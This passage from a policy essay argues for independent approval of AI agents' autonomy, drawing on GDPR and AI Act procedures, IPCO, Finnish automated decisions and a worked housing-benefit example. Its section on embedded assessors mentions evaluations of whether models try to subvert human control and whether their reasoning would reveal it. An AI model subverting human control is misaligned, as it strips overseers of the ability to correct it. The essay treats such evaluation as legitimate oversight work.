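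A reviewer of AI agents could depend less on the applicant's word than a judge approving a wiretap, who can't try it out first. The reviewer could look up the agent's permissions in the office's own systems, choose the emails for the trial and grade the replies.

### Consultation and approval in EU law

Nobody seems to publish a regular EU-wide count of consultations under Article 36 of the GDPR. Most of what is known comes from individual cases. For example, Aena consulted twice, and FC Barcelona had no reason to consult because its risk scores were low.

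A count of consultations would be hard to interpret even if someone published it. If a regulator received only ten in a year, organisations might have reduced their risks or scored them too low. To tell which, the regulator would need to draw a random sample of DPIAs that never led to a consultation and rate the risks itself.

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants to allow these uses must pass its own law. Even then, police need approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding.

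The judge or authority may approve only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must also limit the time, the area and the people covered to what is strictly necessary. These limits resemble the components of a grant of autonomy. London's police, who are outside the EU, need only a senior officer's authorisation under their own policy.

In a justified emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and results. But deletion cannot undo a street stop that officers may already have made. An urgency exception for agents would therefore work best for acts that the deployer can reverse. For example, an office might let its agent sort a sudden surge in emails before anyone approves the wider access it needs, but not let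 it refuse refunds.

The Act also requires national regulators to report each year how many requests for authorisation were decided and what the outcomes were. These reports will show the refusal rate, but not how many requests police narrowed or dropped after an informal conversation with a judge.

### Assessors inside AI companies

AI companies began giving outsiders access in 2026, though no law required it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Outsiders who see the information can instead publish their conclusions.

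Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company kept the right to require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published detailed terms, which are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic:

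| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
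| May the assessor disclose that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment. Its full, unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can read about internal models that the public report has to leave out.

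*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's unusual rules on conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

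Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

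None of these arrangements appears to let an assessor stop a company from deploying a model, so they are not gates. A critical report could still persuade a company or a regulator to act.

These assessments also examine risk, not necessity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether they try it in tests or in internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal it. At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. An assessor could answer all these questions without asking whether OpenAI's internal agents need the permissions they have. A necessity review would compare how well the same research goes with the current agents and with agents that can reach only one project's files, or that need approval to start an expensive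 training run.

The assessors would be well placed to make that comparison because they are already on site, can see records of internal use and have permission to run some of their own tests. The companies would have to widen the agreements.

### What approval would cost in time and money

Suppose approval of an agent took eight weeks, the basic period for a regulator's advice under Article 36, and the supplier released a new model every three months. An office that had to reapply each time would spend about 60 percent of the year waiting, although it could use the agent for drafts in the meantime. A sensible gate would let deployers narrow a grant without new approval and reserve the full review for wider grants and major updates.

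British experience suggests that a regulator can review a large number of applications cheaply if most are simple. IPCO authorised more than 300,000 in 2024, the great majority of them requests for communications data, such as who called whom and when. Its staff decide many of these without a judge. The government gave it £15.31 million for 2025/26, after a cut of about 4 percent. Even if IPCO had spent its entire budget before the cut on authorisations, each would have cost little more than £50 on average. That figure excludes applicants' costs, and an agent with access to a whole organisation's files would take far longer to review than a request for one phone record.

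Demand for approvals can also outgrow a reviewer's budget. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, while IPCO reduced the number of its commissioners and the days they work. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean shallower inspections or slower decisions. A regulator that had to approve every office's email agent would face the same choice between shallower reviews and slower ones, so it might approve common, narrow designs by a general rule and examine only the rest.

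### Who knows enough to judge?

A reviewer needs technical knowledge that judges often lack. British commissioners can turn to a Technology Advisory Panel, whose members come from universities, government and industry. Assessors of AI systems have a deeper problem. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control.

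A necessity review requires less expertise, at least for ordinary office work. An outsider can check a claim such as "Staff approval would delay more than 5 percent of replies beyond two days" by running a trial and timing the replies. The reviewer needs to understand statistics and the office's work, but does not have to predict how a more advanced model might behave. Expertise matters more at the balancing step, where the reviewer has to judge dangers that no trial can measure.

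### Secrecy and capture

Surveillance judges usually hear only from the government, because a suspect who knew about the application would stop using the phone in question. The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can appoint an outside adviser, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must name each adviser appointed. But the adviser does not represent the target as a defence lawyer would.

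An office applying to use an email agent has no comparable reason for secrecy. It could publish the proposed permissions and let customers suggest alternatives, as the Hutterites did in Alberta. Even if it kept its security settings confidential, customers could still point out that most of their questions concern opening hours.

For developers of advanced models, secrecy is a larger obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to rely on its judgment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot with four developers, reported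 no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. Closer access may simply give an assessor more information that a company wants to keep secret.

Outsiders can also become too close to the people they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

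Gyges wrote this in September, before METR had published anything under the new arrangement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor under Anthropic's control would probably not have published that. The review doesn't answer the objection about authority, though, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

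Public reviewers can be vulnerable too, because they may depend on the government for money and information. The Home Secretary signs many of the warrants that British commissioners review and also sets the budget of their office, IPCO. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let the Investigatory Powers Commissioner see certain documents, which no public authority had done before. The commissioner challenged the refusal and got the documents in September 2024.

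In New York, employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose a client. A gate for AI agents could reduce this dependence if a regulator assigned reviewers at random and paid them from a fee that every applicant owes, whether or not the agent passes.

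## What would the test look like for one agent?

The example below shows the kind of evidence an independent reviewer might need to assess one agent. The city, the agent and all the figures are invented.

The city's housing-benefit office receives 10,000 reports a month from tenants whose rent, income or household has changed. About 3,000 of these lower the tenant's benefit, and the rest raise it. Tenants who wait weeks for an increase can fall behind on their rent, so the city wants the office to decide 95 percent of changes within five days. The office has tried three designs of an agent. All three read only the file of the tenant concerned, but they differ in which decisions staff have to approve.

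| Design | Who decides | Decided within five days | Wrongful cuts a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agent | Staff decide everything | 74% | 13 |
| A | The agent drafts every decision and staff approve it | 82% | 12 |
| B | The agent decides increases alone and sends every cut to staff | 95.5% | 14 |
| C | The agent decides everything alone | 97% | 60 |

A wrongful cut is a reduction that the tenant's circumstances did not justify. B has slightly more of them than A because some changes raise one part of a benefit and lower another, and the agent sometimes mistakes such changes for increases.

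### Taking the designs through the four steps

Deciding claims promptly is a legitimate aim, and the city has worded it without mentioning an agent. B and C also need a legal basis, because they make decisions about people's money that nobody reviews. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions if a national law authorises them and protects people's rights. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, relies on two Finnish acts for its automated decisions. This example assumes the city has a similar law.

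All three designs are suitable, since each is faster than staff working alone.

At the necessity step, staff alone and design A both miss the target, while B and C reach it. C still fails the step, because B meets the target while giving the agent less autonomy. C's extra 1.5 percentage points don't count in its favor, because the city did not ask for them. The office should also try narrower versions of B, such as one in which the agent decides only small increases on its own. These can be only slightly slower than B and still meet the target, since B beats it by only half a percentage point.

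That leaves the balancing step for B. Each month, B decides 1,350 more changes on time than A and makes two more wrongful cuts, which is 675 extra timely decisions for each extra wrongful cut. Most people would probably accept that, particularly if tenants can get a wrongful cut reversed quickly. The office would also have to add one harm that the table leaves out. If the agent wrongly grants an increase, the tenant may later have to repay it.

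If each count came from one full month, the office can conclude that C, with 60 wrongful cuts, makes more of them than B, with 14. It can't conclude that B makes more than A, with 12, because chance could easily explain a difference of two.

### Raising the target to 97 percent

If the city had set the target at 97 percent, only C would have met it. C would then have passed the necessity step, although the agent, the staff and the tenants would be the same. Under a strict reading of the German test, C passes even with a target of 95 percent, because that reading compares B with what C achieves rather than with the target.

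So whoever sets the target can decide whether C passes. A project manager who prefers C could wait for the trial results and then announce that the city needs 97 percent. The margin can have the same effect. With that target, B passes if the city tolerates a shortfall of 2 points and fails if it tolerates only 1.

C might still fail the balancing step. Compared with B, it decides 150 more changes on time each month but makes 46 more wrongful cuts, or about three extra timely decisions for each extra wrongful cut. A deployer can make C look much better by comparing it with A, because C then gains 1,500 timely decisions for 48 wrongful cuts, or about 31 for each. Nearly all of that gain comes from letting the agent decide increases, which B also allows. The assessor should therefore compare each design with the next narrower one.

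The assessor should also look for designs between B and C before accepting that only C can reach 97 percent. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, automatically ends some benefits when an official register shows, for example, that the recipient has died. The city could let its agent make cuts like these and leave the rest to staff. This design might reach 97 percent with far fewer than 60 wrongful cuts, but the office would have to test it.

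### Six rules for the procedure

The example suggests a procedure with six rules, in this order:

1. Someone outside the project team sets the aim, the target and the margin before anyone tests a design.
2. The office tests less autonomous alternatives, including no agent.
3. It records all the results, including those for designs it rejects.
4. The approver grants the narrowest autonomy that reaches the target, for a limited time.
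5. Specified changes to the model, the tools, the task or the law reopen the decision.
6. The office publishes its reasons.

Rule 1 prevents a deployer from fitting the aim to the design it already wants, as Marion did when it insisted on a single source of water. In the city, a council committee could set the target after hearing from tenants' groups. It should base the target on what happens to tenants who wait longer than five days, not on what the agent can do. But a committee knows less about the work than the office does, and may choose a target that no design can reach. It should be able to correct such a mistake, but only if it publishes a reason and the office reconsiders every design against the new target.

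Rule 2 addresses the fault in FC Barcelona's assessment, which assumed face matching from the start. The office already has figures from the months before it introduced an agent. It should also test a program with fixed rules. Kela uses such programs, without machine learning, to award child benefit and to cancel some housing allowances, so the city can't assume that simple increases require an agent. The extra tests take time, and the office will have to test some designs that it rightly expects to fail.

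Rule 3 makes it harder to dismiss an alternative without evidence, as Aena dismissed the identity card. The office could also ask, as IPCO's TAP does, whether the testing is statistically meaningful. Finding wrongful cuts takes a lot of staff time because somebody has to reread the decisions. At five minutes each, a month's 3,000 cuts would take 250 hours. The office can at least test C safely by recording what the agent would have decided while staff make the actual decisions.

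### Why a grant should expire

A permission can easily outlast the reasons for it, as open internet access did at the UK's AI Security Institute. An expiry date forces somebody to review the permission.

The city might approve design B for twelve months. If nobody renews the approval, the office goes back to design A, so tenants still get decisions. But the office would decide 1,350 fewer changes on time each month, which would put the approver under pressure to renew without reading the evidence. The office can reduce that pressure by applying for renewal three months before the approval expires. It also has to keep enough trained staff to run design A, which reduces any savings it hoped to make by employing fewer people.

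Official procedures seldom include such a date. The EDPB's template has a field for an end date or expiry conditions, but only where they apply, such as for a project of limited duration. American federal agencies must recertify any waiver from their AI rules annually, but they do not have to reapprove the AI system itself annually.

### What should reopen the decision?

Some changes can't wait until the approval expires. For this agent, the approver could list five:

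- The supplier replaces the underlying model.
- The office connects the agent to another tool or database.
- The office gives it another task, such as choosing which tenants to investigate.
- The law on housing benefit changes.
- A check finds 25 or more wrongful cuts in a month.

An Australian case shows why the law belongs on the list. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* summarises an August 2025 report by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman on a system that automatically cancelled job seekers' income support without considering their circumstances. After a change in the law, officials who found that someone had no reasonable excuse for missing an obligation also had to decide whether to cancel the payments. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody coded that step into the system, partly because officials wrongly assumed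 that the people drafting the law knew how the system worked. A rule that reopened the grant whenever the law changed would have made someone check the system against the new law.

The figure of 25 is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. If B makes 14 wrongful cuts a month on average, chance alone will produce 25 or more in about one month out of 200. If the average doubles to 28, a full check will find at least 25 about three times out of four. Rereading only a tenth of the cuts would be much less useful, because the office would find one or two wrongful ones on average before the doubling and about three after it, a difference too small to notice reliably. The office could instead reread every cut in one month of each quarter.

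To limit the work of reopening, the approver could ask for only a short retest on saved cases after a minor update, and require the full procedure if the results get worse. The office also needs a rule about who may change the agent's settings, because staff could otherwise expand what it does without replacing the model or adding a tool.

Canada has a similar rule for government algorithms. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells departments to complete its questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before they put it into production. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The second assessment checks that the department built what it described, which could reveal permissions an agent gained during development. But the department sets its own schedule for updates, and the approval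 does not lapse if an update is late.

### Finland's published deployment decisions

Finland's rules for public bodies come closest to the last three steps of this procedure. An amendment, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), requires an authority to make a formal decision before it starts deciding cases automatically. The authority must give reasons, name the decision-maker and publish the decision on its website. It must make a new decision if a change requires it to reassess whether the conditions for automation still hold. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules it applied to each case and where a person took part.

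One of these decisions closely resembles the invented example. Kela's *Yleisen asumistuen automaattipäätökset, kun asiakkaat eivät ole toimittaneet asumistuen vuositarkistushakemusta määräaikaan mennessä* (2024) concerns people who do not return the annual review form for their housing allowance. Kela writes to them about two months beforehand and warns that payments will stop. If the form has not arrived five days before the next payment, software ends the allowance. People can appeal, and staff check a random sample of the automatic decisions.

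Design B would send all of these cases to staff. Kela's reason for automating them is that they depend only on unambiguous facts. Whether a form arrived is unambiguous, but the reason it didn't arrive is not, and the software can't distinguish someone in hospital from someone who has moved abroad. A necessity test would assess whether a phone call from staff before the cut would prevent enough mistakes to justify the delay.

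The decision contains no such comparison, because the law doesn't require one. It also has no expiry date. It reports that Kela tested the procedure thoroughly but gives no results. The head of Kela's development unit approved it, and the automatic decisions began on the same day.

A second decision, Kela's *Myönnetyn eläke- tai kuntoutusetuuden perusteella tehtävä automaattinen yleisen asumistuen lakkautus- tai oikaisupäätös* (2024), concerns a software robot that ends or corrects the allowance when someone starts receiving a pension or rehabilitation benefit. Its legal reasons are almost word for word the same as in the first, so a reader learns little about why this particular procedure is safe. Some repetition is natural, since both procedures have to meet the same conditions. The robot had already been working since May 2022, because the law gave existing systems 18 months to obtain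 a decision.

Private bodies that perform public tasks must follow the rules too. Varma's *Adoption decision* (2026) concerns automatic decisions to end self-employed people's pension insurance. The insurer's management team approved the procedure on 10 February 2026, two days before it came into use. The decision is public, but that left outsiders little time to object.

Publication is therefore useful only if the law specifies what the reasons must contain. The city's reasons would have to include the table of designs, the target and who set it, the permissions granted and the expiry date. But some details could help an attacker or a dishonest claimant, so the office may have to withhold its security settings and the exact rules it uses to detect fraud.

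Finland's procedure does not apply to agents like the one in the example, which interprets a tenant's letter and chooses its next step. A person has to write the rules in advance, and both Kela and Traficom exclude machine learning from their automated decisions. Finland has, in effect, avoided the question of whether agents are necessary for this kind of decision by not using them for it.

### Which agents need the full procedure?

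An agent that formats the minutes of the city's meetings doesn't need a trial with 10,000 cases. A deployer could begin with a short screening and use the full procedure if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Can the agent refuse, reduce or delay something a person is entitled to, without approval?
- Can it do anything else without approval that would be hard to undo?
- Does it choose people for investigation?
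- Can it combine access to sensitive information with a way to send information out?

B and C would need the full procedure. A might need only the screening if it can only show a draft to the caseworker. The office would still have to carry out a DPIA for A if the data processing is high-risk.

The third question covers agents that leave every decision to staff. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects benefit claims for review. The department says staff will make every decision. But being chosen for a review can be stressful in itself, and a biased model could select some groups far more often than others. As with SyRI, staff who look at one claim at a time would have trouble noticing this pattern.

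Screening saves a lot of work. Suppose the city has 40 agents, and each takes half a working day to screen and 30 working days to put through the full procedure. Putting all 40 through the full procedure would take 1,200 days. If they are screened first and only five need the full procedure, the total falls to 170 days.

The screening also lets deployers avoid all the later rules by giving a wrong answer. The city should therefore treat "don't know" as "yes". The Canadian questionnaire does the opposite: the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that hasn't checked whether its system could harm someone may then get a lower risk level than one that has checked and found a danger. The city should also publish each completed screening, and an inspector should recheck some at random.

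### What happened at the American deadline

The United States has tried a simpler gate on a much larger scale. The White House budget office gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies must also compare the expected benefits with their existing processes, so they consider the alternative of no agent but not the designs between that and the proposed agent. Small pilots of limited duration are exempt, so an agency can test a system before it meets all the requirements.

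FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply with a federal deadline for managing AI risk, and some did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs provided the required information for 90 deployed systems, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards. A deadline with consequences seems to have made some agencies withdraw systems, though the published figures don't show whether those systems were the most dangerous or the least useful.

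Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their systems. The Department of Energy had applied it to two Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but dropped it in its April list, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a system for managing records. Each change removed the duty to apply the safeguards around the time that duty took effect. Both changes may have been correct, since an assistant that helps staff write documents is not obviously a danger to anyone's rights. Under the city's procedure, though, an office could change its screening answers only by publishing what it had got wrong.

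Even the agencies that reported compliance had gaps. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact systems. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published updated inventories. FedScoop found these gaps because agencies must publish their inventories, but publication did not make any agency switch the systems off.
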